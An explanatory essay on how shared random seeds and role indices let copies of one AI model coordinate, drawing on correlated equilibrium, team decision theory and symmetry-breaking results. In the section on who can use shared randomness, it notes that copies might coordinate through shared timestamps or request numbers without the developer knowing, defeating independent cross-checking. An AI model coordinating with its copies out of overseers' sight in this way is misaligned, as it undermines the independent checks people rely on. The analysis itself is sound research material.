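# Shared random seeds as coordination devices for copies of one AI model

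## Correlated equilibrium and shared seeds

A shared random seed is a number that several copies of one AI model use as the starting point for their random choices. Copies that start from the same number can reach the same "random" result without exchanging a message. Game theorists worked out the general version of this arrangement, called correlated equilibrium, in the 1970s, and their results apply to seeds with little change.

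In the smallest case, an operator runs the same model twice, asks each run to pick heads or tails, and gives each run 1 point if the picks match and 0 if they differ. The runs cannot communicate. If each flips its own fair coin, both get heads with probability 1/4 and both get tails with probability 1/4, so they match half the time. If both use a shared seed in the same way to make their pick, they always match, and an onlooker without the seed still cannot predict the pick.

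### Instances, seeds and draws

An instance, or copy, is one run of a model. All instances of a model have the same weights, which are the numbers that training produced. An instance's policy is the rule that maps the input it receives to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Two instances of one model share a policy, but they may receive different prompts, documents or random numbers.

Language models normally generate text by sampling. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. The random numbers come from a pseudorandom generator, which Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe as a deterministic algorithm whose output behaves like random draws for practical purposes. The seed sets the generator's initial state, which determines the whole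 sequence, so runs that use the same seed and make the same draws get the same numbers.

*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) lists the time of execution, the processor time and a number written into the source code among the usual sources of a seed. If the seed is written into the source code, every copy that runs the code has the same seed, whether or not anyone intended it.

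Shared randomness means random draws that several instances all observe or can all compute. Draws are independent if knowing one instance's result doesn't help predict another's once their common policy is known. If two copies draw independently and each picks heads 90 percent of the time, they will still agree in 82 percent of rounds because of their common policy.

A language model needs a random number generator to make a fair flip, because models are bad at producing independent draws on their own. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) studied models in games like matching pennies, where one player wins by matching and the other by mismatching. Models that could see their past choices alternated, filled quotas or stuck to one side. When given an external randomizer as a tool, every model closely followed the prescribed probabilities.

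### Payoff tables and Nash equilibrium

A payoff table lists what each player receives for every combination of actions. Here is the heads-or-tails game, with the first instance choosing the row, the second choosing the column, and the first instance's payoff written first:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Tails** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

It is a matching game: it pays instances for choosing the same action. A spreading game pays them for choosing different ones.

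A player using a pure strategy chooses one action with certainty. A player using a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action and draws one at random, independently of the other players. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one such equilibrium.

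The heads-or-tails game has three Nash equilibria: both players always pick heads, both always pick tails, or both flip fair coins. Flipping coins is an equilibrium because heads and tails each earn 1/2 on average against a fair flipper, so neither player gains by changing. It is also the worst of the three, since each player averages 1/2 instead of the 1 they would get in the other two. If both players always pick heads, they do as well as they would with a shared seed and need no randomness, so this game alone gives no reason to use seeds.

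### The one-channel game

A better reason comes from a game that introduces the work on radio networks in *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (Cigler and Faltings, 2014). Two transmitters share one channel. Each earns 1 if it transmits alone and 0 if it stays quiet. If both transmit, their signals collide and each loses an amount c.

| | Quiet | Transmit |
|---|---|---|
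| **Quiet** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Transmit** | 1, 0 | −c, −c |

Two copies of a model that might both grab the one free slot on a server face much the same problem.

The game has two pure equilibria, in each of which one player transmits while the other stays quiet. The transmitter's payoff would fall from 1 to 0 if it went quiet, and the quiet player's would fall from 0 to −c if it transmitted. Both equilibria are efficient, since the total payoff of 1 is the most the channel can yield, but unfair, since one player gets all of it.

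In the third equilibrium, which is mixed, each player transmits with probability t. Transmitting earns (1 − t) − ct on average, and staying quiet earns 0. A player is willing to mix only if these payoffs are equal, so t = 1/(1 + c). (Cigler and Faltings mistakenly give this as the probability of staying quiet.) The equilibrium is fair, but each player's expected payoff is 0, the same as without a channel.

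Roth's lecture notes *Correlated Equilibria* (2017) give a numerical example of this, with drivers at a crossroads and a crash cost of 100. In equilibrium, each driver goes with probability 1/101. Both wait about 98 percent of the time, and they crash about once in ten thousand rounds. A designer who controls both drivers and cares only about their total payoff can beat the equilibrium by making each go half as often, but the total is then 1/(2(1 + c)), where c is the crash cost, so it never exceeds a half.

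If both players instead follow the same coin flip, the first transmits and the second stays quiet on heads, and they swap on tails. Each player averages 1/2, the total is 1 in every round, and they never collide. Independent draws cannot reproduce this, because the chance of a collision is then the product of the two players' chances of transmitting, which is zero only if one player never transmits. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) proves the corresponding result for learned policies: independent policies cannot represent a distribution in which exactly one of two agents acts and each is equally likely to be the one, but policies that all receive a public random signal can. The agents still act independently given any one value of the signal, and their actions are correlated only when averaged over its values.

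Besides the shared coin flip, each copy needs a role index, a label such as "copy 1 of 2" that differs between instances and identifies the copy as the first or second player. Without these labels, two identical copies that read the same flip do the same thing, so every attempt to transmit ends in a collision.

### Aumann's definition

The coin is a simple example of what Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, made possible in general. Robert Aumann let players base their actions on random events that need not be independent of each other. In a review fifty years later, Forges and Ray (2024) retell one of the examples. A device picks A, B or C with equal probability. It informs player 1 only whether the pick was A, and player 2 only whether it was C, and each player then chooses an action in the light of that scrap of information. A correlated equilibrium,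 on this account, is a Nash equilibrium of the enlarged game, meaning the original game with the device added. (The name itself first appeared in a paper by Robert Rosenthal the same year.)

The correlation device is whatever produces the signals, and it needs no information about the game. Cigler and Faltings suggest a common clock or the decimal part of a stock price, and a seed works just as well. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) defines a correlated policy using a single seed, drawn at the start of an episode and used throughout, which can induce any correlation between the players' choices.

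Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gave the definition that is easier to calculate with. The device draws a list of actions, one for each player, from a joint distribution p and recommends to each player the action listed for it. Then p is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying the recommendation it receives while the others obey theirs. Aumann showed that the two definitions allow the same distributions of play.

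In symbols, write uᵢ for player i's payoff, aᵢ for the action that the device recommends to player i, bᵢ for any other action open to that player, and a₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone else. Then for every i, aᵢ and bᵢ:

Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

In this inequality, called the obedience inequality, both sums run over all possible a₋ᵢ. It means that a player who treats their recommendation as evidence about what the device recommended to the others, and expects the others to obey, does at least as well by obeying as by switching to any other action.

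The coin in the one-channel game produces a correlated equilibrium because neither player gains by disobeying it. A player told to transmit knows the other is quiet, so obeying earns 1 and disobeying earns 0. A player told to stay quiet knows the other is transmitting, so obeying earns 0 and disobeying earns −c.

Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium the players randomize independently, so p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) is the probability of aᵢ multiplied by the probability of a₋ᵢ. The probability of aᵢ appears in every term on both sides of the inequality and cancels. The remaining condition is that aᵢ be a best response to the other players' mixture, which holds in a Nash equilibrium for every action a player uses with positive probability. The player learns nothing about the others from the recommendation and was already willing to follow it. Aumann adds that any lottery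 over Nash equilibria is a correlated equilibrium, which covers the coin flip between the two pure equilibria of the channel game.

The inequality is linear in p, so a designer can use a linear program to find a game's correlated equilibrium with, say, the highest total payoff. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that computing a Nash equilibrium is much harder in general.

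A shared random signal does not guarantee that players will follow it. Aumann's example is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets 0. If a coin chose who defects, both players would average 3. But the player assigned to cooperate knows that the other is defecting, and gets 1 instead of 0 by defecting too. The same problem arises when two copies draw their rock-paper-scissors throws from one seed. They tie every round if both follow the seed, but a copy that draws rock can infer that the other drew rock too, and win with paper. Garrido-Merchán notes that the game's only correlated equilibrium is uniform over all nine combinations of throws, which is equivalent to independent fair draws.

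Aumann's main result in 1987 was that players' actions form a correlated equilibrium if the players start from the same prior probabilities and it is common knowledge that each maximizes its expected payoff given its information. No player has to randomize, because each takes a definite action that is random only in the sense that the others lack information about it. A pseudorandom generator fits this account well, since its output is random only to someone who lacks the seed. A common prior also seems more plausible for copies of one model than for people, because the copies have the same weights and can differ only in the inputs they have received.

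### Public signals and private recommendations

Every player sees a public signal in full, whereas a private recommendation shows one player its own action and hides the others'. A driver at a traffic light sees only the lamp facing their own road, so the lamp is a private recommendation. If one road always has green when the other has red, the driver can deduce the other lamp, and the light works as a public signal. If there is also a phase in which both roads have red, a driver at a red light can't tell whether the cross traffic is moving or waiting. This uncertainty can be useful, and Aumann's device with A, B and C relies on it to get both players a higher payoff than any Nash equilibrium would. A bare seed is a public signal, because any copy that holds it and knows how it maps to actions can work out every other copy's recommendation. To make the recommendations private, something outside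 the copies has to keep the seed and give each copy only its own recommendation.

### When shared randomness helps, and who can use it

Whether a shared seed works better than independent draws depends on the game. It helps two copies that are trying to match on heads or tails. It also helps two copies using one channel if they have role indices, but without those indices they collide. In rock-paper-scissors, it gives an advantage to whichever copy first considers that the seed is shared.

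It also matters who can exploit the seed. *Dicey Games* (2026), a study of shared randomness in distributed systems, remarks that universal access to a common source is rarely realistic. But a developer who runs all the copies can pass one seed to every instance, attach role indices and write the rule that turns the seed into actions. The instances might also coordinate without the developer. If their prompts happen to contain the same random-looking data, such as a timestamp or a request number, identical weights could lead them to use it in the same way. A developer who was counting on one copy to check another's work independently would not have arranged this and might not notice it.

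## When a shared seed beats independent draws

For two copies with a fixed policy, whether a shared seed helps depends only on the payoffs and can be calculated in one line. A similar calculation, also for a fixed policy, covers larger groups in which a certain share of the copies should act. A developer who can also change the policy will often find a deterministic plan that does at least as well as any random one.

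### A test on the payoffs

Suppose two copies each pick action A with probability p and action B otherwise. Let u(X,Y) be the payoff to a copy that picks X while the other picks Y, where X and Y can each be A or B. Using the same u for both copies requires the game to be symmetric. This excludes ordinary matching pennies, in which one player wants the choices to match and the other wants them to differ.

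If the copies draw independently, both pick A with probability p², both pick B with probability (1 − p)², and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability p(1 − p). If they turn one seed into an action in the same way, the mixed outcomes disappear, and the copies both pick A with probability p and both pick B with probability 1 − p. The seed has therefore moved probability p(1 − p) onto each of the two matching outcomes and taken the same amount away from each mixed one. Each copy's average payoff changes by

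p(1 − p) · [u(A,A) + u(B,B) − u(A,B) − u(B,A)]

The factor p(1 − p) is never negative, so whether the seed helps depends on the sign of the bracket. The bracket is the sum of the two payoffs for choosing alike minus the sum of the two payoffs for choosing differently. If it is positive, the seed helps, and if it is negative, independent draws are better. If p is 0 or 1, the copies aren't randomizing and the seed changes nothing.

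| Game (A / B) | u(A,A) | u(A,B) | u(B,A) | u(B,B) | Bracket | p | Independent | Shared seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads or tails | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Chicken (swerve / straight) | 6 | 2 | 7 | 0 | −3 | 2/3 | 4.67 | 4.00 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (cooperate / defect) | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 | 2.25 | 2.00 |

Heads or tails is matching pennies except that both players want to match, and a shared seed doubles their payoff. In Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, and each wants to go straight while the other swerves. With these payoffs, each driver swerves with probability 2/3 in the mixed Nash equilibrium. A shared seed raises the chance that both swerve and the chance that they crash by the same amount, but the drivers lose more from the extra crashes than they gain from the extra swerving.

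In the prisoner's dilemma the loss is small, at most a quarter of a point, and different payoffs can turn it into a gain. If a lone defector got 4 instead of 5 and each player got 2 instead of 1 for mutual defection, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but the bracket would be +1 and the seed would help. The sign therefore has to be calculated from the payoffs each time.

Copies' choices can also be partly correlated, for instance because the copies use a common input only in some cases. Let r be the correlation between their choices, which is 1 if they always choose alike and 0 if they draw independently. The change in average payoff is r times the expression above, so a negative r produces a gain when the bracket is negative. Suppose the two drivers in Chicken read one coin in opposite ways, so that exactly one swerves each time. Then r is −1, p is 1/2 and each driver averages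 4.5, compared with 3.75 for independent fair flips. The drivers need a role index to read the coin this way.

### Many copies and a target fraction

Sometimes a certain share of the copies should act. After a server failure, say, a third of them should retry at once while the rest wait. Suppose that each of n copies acts with probability p and that any two copies' choices have correlation r. Each copy's choice, counted as 1 or 0, has variance p(1 − p), and each pair has covariance r · p(1 − p). The total number of acting copies collects n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, and dividing by n² gives the variance of the fraction f that acts:

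Var(f) = p(1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

If q is the target and the loss is (f − q)², the expected loss is (p − q)² plus the variance of f. Correlation between the copies affects only the variance, so a developer who checks that each copy acts a third of the time will not detect even a strong correlation.

For four copies and a target of 1/3, independent draws with p = 1/3 give an expected loss of 1/18, or about 0.056. With a shared seed, all four act or none do, and the expected loss is 2/9, or about 0.222, which is twice the loss of 1/9 from never acting. Real models come close to the shared-seed loss. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) measured losses of 0.21 and 0.19 for groups of four whose members all saw the same identifier.

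Weak correlation matters more as the group grows. With r = 0.01, the fraction of a thousand copies that acts has 11 times the variance it would have if the copies were independent, which is about the variance for 91 independent copies. Adding more copies can't bring the variance below r · p(1 − p).

The formula also gives a lower loss than independent draws when r is negative. At r = −1/(n − 1) the variance is zero, so the same number of copies acts every time. Three copies with role indices can do this by letting a seed pick which one acts. But if it doesn't matter which copy acts, they don't need a seed, because copy 1 can act every time. Four copies with the same target can't hit 1/3 exactly, but if copy 1 always acts and the others never do, the loss is (1/4 − 1/3)², or about 0.007, which is an eighth of the loss from independent draws.

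### Why a team with one goal needs no seed

The fixed plan for the four copies and always saying heads in heads or tails both illustrate the general result that, when all members of a team want the same outcome, some deterministic plan does at least as well as any given random plan. The random parts of a plan are the shared seed and each member's private draws. Fixing all of these at particular values leaves a deterministic plan, in which each member has a rule for what to do given what it observes. The random plan's expected payoff is the average payoff of these deterministic plans, weighted by the probabilities of the values. An average can't exceed its largest term, so at least one of the deterministic plans does as well as the random plan, and the developer can write that one into the copies' instructions.

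Deshpande and Kulkarni (2022), in *The Quantum Advantage in Decentralized Control*, prove that shared randomness can't beat the best deterministic plan for teams whose members get separate, noisy observations and can't talk. *Non-signaling Approximations of Stochastic Team Problems* (2019) gives a geometric explanation. The random plans form a convex set with the deterministic plans at its corners, and a linear cost is always lowest at some corner.

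Deshpande and Kulkarni's example has two agents who try to estimate a hidden bit. Each sees the bit through its own noise and outputs a 0 or a 1, and the team's estimate is 0 if the outputs agree and 1 if they differ. One might expect a shared random number to help the agents combine their evidence. It doesn't. The best they can do is to have the worse-informed agent output 0 every time while the better-informed one reports what it sees, or sometimes to ignore both observations, if being right about one value of the bit is worth much more. If the agents' observations are right 80 and 70 percent of the time, and both values are equally likely and equally important, the team is right 80 percent of the time. (Entangled quantum particles can beat this bound in some versions of the problem, but an ordinary seed can't.)

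The argument for a fixed plan depends on three conditions, any of which can fail. First, the seed must be unrelated to the state of the world. If the seed comes from the clock and server load depends on the time of day, the seed carries information about load, and *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games* (2021) finds that signals correlated with the world help. Second, the copies must be distinguishable, because the fixed plan may give different rules to different members. Third, the members must share one goal. In the one-channel game, where each transmitter wants the channel for itself, a coin flip is fairer than any fixed plan for a single round.

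The remaining condition is that the team must know how likely each situation is, because the best frozen plan is best only on average over those situations and may do badly in some of them.

### Noisy views of the payoffs

Copies of a model often work from slightly different information. One may have read a longer log than another, or a different summary of the same document. Jessica Taylor's *Buridan's ass in coordination games* (2018) shows how such differences can make a deterministic plan fail.

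Two players each choose X or Y. If both choose X, each gets 1. If both choose Y, each gets u, a number between 0 and 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. They can agree on a plan only before u takes its value. Players who saw u exactly would choose Y whenever u was at least 1, and each would get max(1, u).

In Taylor's version neither player sees u. Each gets its own reading, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between u − ε and u + ε for some small ε. The obvious rule is to choose Y if the reading is at least 1. But if u is very close to 1, one player may read slightly less than 1 and the other slightly more, so both get nothing.

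Taylor's first result is that no other rule escapes the problem. As long as the players choose independently given their readings, no pair of policies guarantees more than max(1, u) − 1/2 for every u. The proof follows player 1's overall probability of choosing Y, averaged over the possible readings. Call it τ(u). It changes continuously with u, because a small shift in u only slightly shifts the range of readings. One of three cases must hold:

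- τ(0) is at least 1/2. Then take u = 0. Choosing Y earns nothing there, and player 1 chooses X at most half the time, so the average payoff is at most 1/2. Players who knew u would get 1.
- τ(2) is at most 1/2. Then take u = 2. Player 1 chooses X at least half the time and earns at most 1 when it does, so the average is at most 1.5. Players who knew u would get 2.
- τ(0) is below 1/2 and τ(2) is above it. By continuity, τ(u) equals exactly 1/2 for some u in between. There player 1 is in effect flipping a fair coin, so the players match half the time whatever player 2 does, and they average at most half of max(1, u).

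Her second result shows what a shared random number can do. Let both players also see R, a number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each player computes, from its own reading V,

f(V) = (V − 1 + √ε) / (2√ε)

and chooses Y if R is less than f(V). The function f climbs from 0 at V = 1 − √ε to 1 at V = 1 + √ε, so a player becomes gradually more likely to choose Y as its reading rises. With this rule the players are sure of at least max(1, u) − 2√ε − ε, whatever u is.

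The proof rests on how rarely the players disagree. Their readings differ by at most 2ε and f has slope 1/(2√ε), so their values of f differ by at most √ε. They choose differently only if R lands between those two values, which has probability at most √ε. If u is more than √ε + ε away from 1, both players are certain to make the better choice and they lose nothing. If u is closer to 1 than that, X and Y are worth nearly the same. The players then lose at most √ε + ε by agreeing on the worse option, plus a little for the rare mismatch, and the bound follows. (Taylor's own proof assumes that players who match always get at least 1, which is false when u is just under 1 and both choose Y. The bound holds anyway.)

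With ε = 0.0001, players who share R always come within about 0.02 of what they'd get if they knew u. Without R, every pair of policies falls at least 0.5 short for some u. The guarantee weakens as ε grows, and beyond about 0.05 it no longer rules out a shortfall of 0.5.

An appendix extends the method to any game with a common payoff and any number of players. Each player scores every joint plan by its own noisy estimate, gives higher-scoring plans more probability, and uses the shared seed R to pick one. Since the estimates are close, the players nearly always pick the same plan.

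Commenters on the post asked why R has to be random and why the players couldn't agree in advance on R = 0.5. The rule would then become "choose Y if the reading is above 1", which fails when u = 1. Any other fixed R moves the failure to another u. Taylor replied that her results are about the worst u, and that R comes after u. For any given u, only a small share of the possible values of R make the rule fail. If an adversary could see R before choosing u, the guarantee would no longer hold. One commenter concluded that the players benefit from sharing something their adversary can't see, not from randomness itself.

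I think both sides were right. If u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the players mismatch with probability ε/3 under any fixed threshold near 1. The same is true with a random R, since R only picks among such thresholds. The seed spreads the mismatches out so that no single situation has a high chance of a mismatch, but it doesn't reduce their number across all situations.

A developer who knows roughly which inputs the copies will get can therefore fix the threshold at a point where close calls are rare. Taylor writes that players with a prior over u don't need randomness. She compares the choice to Quicksort, an algorithm that sorts a list by repeatedly splitting it around a chosen element. Choosing that element by a fixed rule works well on the expected lists, while choosing it at random works well on every list, including one that somebody has arranged to be slow. Copies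 that take input from the public face a similar risk of arranged inputs, because a user who learns the threshold can write requests that fall right on it.

Statisticians have met the same obstacle in studying replicability, or when two runs of a method on separate samples return the same answer. Suppose two copies each toss the same biased coin many times and must report the same estimate of its bias. Rounding to the nearest hundredth usually works, but if the true bias is 0.505, each copy is about as likely to round up as down. Chen, Bastan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of List Replicability*, note that every method has such hard cases, even for one coin. *Replicability and stability in learning* (2023) finds that, for many learning tasks, every method has a hard case, using a higher-dimensional analogue of the continuity argument in Taylor's third case.

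A shared seed solves the rounding problem by randomly shifting the rounding grid. Two estimates a tenth of a grid step apart then fall on different sides of a boundary only a tenth of the time, whatever the true bias is. Hopkins and Moran (2025) report in *The Role of Randomness in Stability* that without shared randomness, the worst-case chance of agreement is at most 1/2 for any non-trivial task. The seed can be short, since their theorem on how many shared bits are enough gives eight bits for 99 percent agreement on one coin.

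Requiring less agreement between runs doesn't remove the need for a shared seed. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye, 2025) shows that two runs of a learner that sorts items into two classes must share at least one random bit, even if they need to agree on only half of the items.

### An opponent who must not foresee the choice

In Taylor's game, the adversary is mostly a way to describe worst cases. Some teams face a real adversary, such as an attacker who has studied how a group of monitoring agents divides its attention. If the agents follow a deterministic plan, the attacker can predict it and exploit the gaps.

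*Dicey Games* analyzes a game between a team of three and a player called the Devil. All four say heads or tails at the same time, and the team wins if all four match. The Devil knows the team's strategy but can't see its random draws, which the paper calls dice. If the team always says heads, the Devil says tails and wins every time. If the three flip separate fair coins, they win with probability 1/8. If they share one die, they act as a single player and win with probability 1/2.

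The freezing argument from the common-goal case fails here. Some frozen plan beats heads and another beats tails, but no frozen plan beats both. The team needs a good average result whichever one the Devil says, and only a mixture of plans provides that.

Between these extremes lies a case where each pair of players shares a die that the third can't see. Each player then sees two of the three dice. The team can easily get 1/4, by letting two players match through their common die while the third acts separately. A natural attempt to use all three dice is for each player to say heads if its two dice, which show numbers between 0 and 1, add up to at most 1. This also gives 1/4. (The paper says 1/6, but the three conditions hold together with probability 1/4.)

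In the best strategy, each player says heads if both of its dice are above a threshold α, and tails otherwise. All three players say heads only if all three dice are high, which has probability (1 − α)³. All three say tails if at least two dice are low. One low die isn't enough, because one player can't see it and says heads. The probability of at least two low dice is 3α²(1 − α) + α³, or 3α² − 2α³.

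The Devil will pick whichever side the team is less likely to agree on, so the team should make the two probabilities equal. Setting (1 − α)³ = 3α² − 2α³ simplifies to α³ − 3α + 1 = 0, which gives α ≈ 0.347 and a winning probability of about 0.278. To show that this is optimal, the paper proves that the team loses nothing by cutting each die's range into two intervals, then uses a solver to search those strategies. In general, a die never needs more intervals than the opponent has actions.

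Larger teams get little from pairwise dice. Four players can win with probability 1/4 by splitting into two pairs that each use one die and ignoring the other four dice. Five players can win with probability about 0.139 by splitting into a pair and a trio. The paper conjectures that splitting into pairs, with one trio if the number of players is odd, is always best, and checks this for up to seven players. Six players would win with probability 1/8 this way, compared with 1/64 for separate coins and 1/2 for one die that all of them see.

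*Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) bounds how much a fully shared random source can help a team. If each of k team members has m actions and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, sharing multiplies the payoff that the team can guarantee by at most m to the power k − 1. The three-player game reaches this limit, because sharing raises the guaranteed payoff fourfold, from 1/8 to 1/2. In other games the factor is 1, so the seed doesn't help. *Role of Externally Provided Randomness* gives a condition under which this happens. A random source unrelated to the world helps neither side if the game between two teams has a saddle point without shared randomness, meaning a pair of plans that neither side can improve by changing its own. The game against the Devil has no such point when the team's members draw separately.

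A shared seed protects the copies only if their attacker doesn't know it. *Dicey Games* shows that a shared die is worthless to a team if its opponent, the Devil, can see the roll. The team could do just as well without the die by finding the roll that serves it best against a Devil who knows the roll, and playing as if that roll always came up. Likewise, a seed gives the copies no protection if it is in a public log or comes from a timestamp an attacker can guess.

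### Not knowing which input is shared

So far the players have known which of their random numbers the others could see, but an instance of a model may not know this. Its prompt might contain a job number that every copy received and a request number that only it received, with nothing to show which is which.

Gitton (2022) studies a puzzle called the Correlated Sleeper in *Outer approximations of classical multi-network correlations*. An agent goes through two rounds, says 1 or 2 in each, and wins if its answers match. It remembers nothing between rounds and can't tell them apart, so it is in the same position as two copies with one policy. In each round it sees two numbers between 0 and 1, one on the left and one on the right. One side shows the same number in both rounds, and the other shows a new number each time. A fair coin that the agent never sees decides which side repeats its number.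 The agent must also say 1 half the time on average, since otherwise it could always win by saying 1 in every round.

The agent can use the number from only one side, for instance by answering 1 whenever the left number is below a half. The answers then always match if the left side is the repeated one, and match half the time otherwise. The agent therefore wins with probability 3/4, and Gitton proves that no strategy does better.

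More elaborate rules do worse. If the agent flips a private coin each round to decide which side to trust, it wins with probability 5/8, because it uses the repeated number in both rounds only a quarter of the time. A threshold rule like the one in *Dicey Games*, which outputs 1 if both numbers are high enough, wins with probability about 0.71. Adding the two numbers and using the fractional part of the sum does worst, because the fresh number completely scrambles the repeated one. The answers then match only half the time, as they would with no shared number. Building a seed by mixing a shared job number with a private request number has the same effect.

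## Giving identical copies different roles

In the spreading version of heads or tails, two copies each earn 1 point if their picks differ and nothing if they match. Copies that flip fair coins independently win half the time. Copies with the same policy, input and seed always lose, because their random draws are also the same and nothing else affects their picks. Rewriting the policy can't help, since both copies would run the new one.

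To win, the copies need something that differs between them. A role index is the simplest way to supply it.

### Why identical copies can't split up

The matching and spreading games are formally the same game with one player's labels swapped. Swapping "heads" and "tails" for the second player turns a win for matching into a win for differing. Game theorists normally assume that such a renaming makes no difference. But identical copies always win the matching game, for instance by taking the option that comes first in the alphabet, and with the same draws they always lose the spreading game. The two games therefore can't be equivalent under a theory of rational choice that relies on copies reasoning alike. A better theory wouldn't help the copies in the spreading game either, since both would follow it to the same choice.

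This argument assumes that nothing the copies observe distinguishes them. If they can see player numbers, player 1 can take heads and player 2 tails. A signal that looks different from each copy's position also works, like a traffic light that shows green to one road and red to the other. Actually swapping the labels on the second copy's coin would work too, because both copies would call heads and end up with different sides.

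Computer scientists who study networks of processors treat the two games as separate problems. Agreement requires all the processors to settle on one value, while symmetry breaking requires identical processors to end up in different states. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, credit Dana Angluin with a 1980 proof that anonymous processors can't break symmetry deterministically. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) gives the example of two robots that start side by side, with one charging bay to their left and another to their right. If the robots are identical, they both go left or both go right, so they never charge at the same time.

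Identical copies can take different roles if each has its own source of randomness. Exchanging messages isn't enough without it, because each copy sends exactly what it receives. In the method that Patil and colleagues describe, every player draws k random bits, announces them to the others, and takes its place in the order of the announced numbers. The method fails for two players only if they draw the same number, which has probability 1/2ᵏ. With twenty players and 16 bits each, the chance that any two match is about 0.3 percent.

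Patil and colleagues call this sharing random bits, but the players draw their bits separately and share them afterward. If their generators all started from one seed, they would announce the same number no matter how many bits they used. A developer who fixes one seed for every copy, perhaps to make runs reproducible, therefore disables any tie-breaking that relies on that seed. Theorists have usually assumed independent random sources. According to *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (2021), no earlier work had examined symmetry breaking with correlated ones.

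Patil and colleagues also trained agents on the spreading game. Six methods in which the agents share a policy scored 0 when the agents took their most likely action and 0.5 when they sampled. A seventh method, in which each agent draws a number, announces it and uses it to get a rank, scored 1.0. Adding noise without the ranking left the score at 0.5. One other method reached 1.0 by having the agents act in a fixed order, which amounts to giving them an index.

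### The Platonia dilemma

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes a spreading problem for twenty players. An oil trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers and offers a billion dollars to whoever replies by telegram within 48 hours. If two or more reply, nobody gets anything. The thinkers may not contact one another or share the money.

Douglas Hofstadter describes a game in which twenty people may each send a reply, and a prize is awarded only if exactly one of them does. He calls thinkers superrational if they take into account that the others reason the same way and will reach the same conclusion. If superrational players decide without randomness, either all twenty reply or none does, and nobody wins the prize. His solution is for each player to roll a 20-sided die and reply only if one particular face comes up.

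If each of N copies independently replies with probability p, the probability that exactly one replies is N · p · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. This is largest at p = 1/N. For twenty copies, the maximum is 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.38. About 36 percent of the time no copy replies, and about 26 percent of the time two or more do. As N grows, this maximum falls toward 1/e, or about 0.37.

Suppose that all twenty thinkers see the same roll of a twenty-sided die. Without indices, any rule, such as "reply on a 7", produces either twenty telegrams or none. If each thinker has a different index from 1 to 20, the one whose number comes up can reply, and exactly one telegram arrives every time.

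| Arrangement | Chance of exactly one reply | Each thinker's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Separate dice | 0.38 | 0.019 |
| One die, no indices | 0 | 0 |
| One die and indices | 1 | 0.05 |
| Indices only, thinker 1 always replies | 1 | 1 for thinker 1, 0 for the rest |

Hofstadter also discusses the objection that a thinker whose die comes up wrong can't win by staying silent, so might as well reply. He answers that people who would ignore a bad roll never really decided to roll, and he imagines a button that rolls the die and irrevocably acts on the result. With separate dice, a thinker does have a reason to ignore a bad roll, because the other nineteen all stay silent with probability 0.38. A shared die with indices removes that reason, because the thinker whose number came up is already replying and a second telegram would only cancel the prize. In game-theoretic terms, following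 separate dice isn't a Nash equilibrium, while following a shared die with indices is a correlated equilibrium.

### A seed plus an index

The same arrangement works for any list of roles:

1. Give each of the n copies a different index from 1 to n, and give all of them the same seed.
2. Write the n roles in an order that every copy can reproduce, such as alphabetical order. Roles may repeat, so the list for the Platonia dilemma has one "reply" and nineteen "stay silent" entries.
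3. Have every copy use the seed to shuffle this list with the same code.
4. Have copy i take the i-th role on the shuffled list.

Every copy computes the whole assignment and must use its index only at the last step, to look up its own entry. This ensures that no two copies take the same entry. If copy i instead starts its generator from the seed plus i and draws its own role, the draws behave like independent ones, and the figure for the twenty thinkers returns to 0.38.

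*Shared Randomness and Parallel Rounds in Permutation Sampling* (Huang, 2026) studies the general form of this assignment problem. Each of n processors must write its own entry of a random permutation (an ordering of the numbers from 1 to n). If they draw independently, their entries all differ with probability n!/nⁿ, or about 1 in 43 million for twenty processors. If they all write at once and must produce every ordering with equal probability, they need at least one seed value for each ordering. Twenty processors have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, which requires a seed of about 61 bits. A 64-bit seed has enough values for twenty copies but not for twenty-one.

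The processors need fewer bits if some of them write first, because the others can then see which numbers are still free. By Huang's formula, twenty processors that write in two rounds need about 51 bits. If they write one at a time, they need no shared randomness.

A developer who only wants each copy to have an equal chance at each role can use a much shorter seed. Moving every copy along the list by the same random number of places takes just n seed values. But anyone who knows the list, the indices and one copy's role can work out all the other roles.

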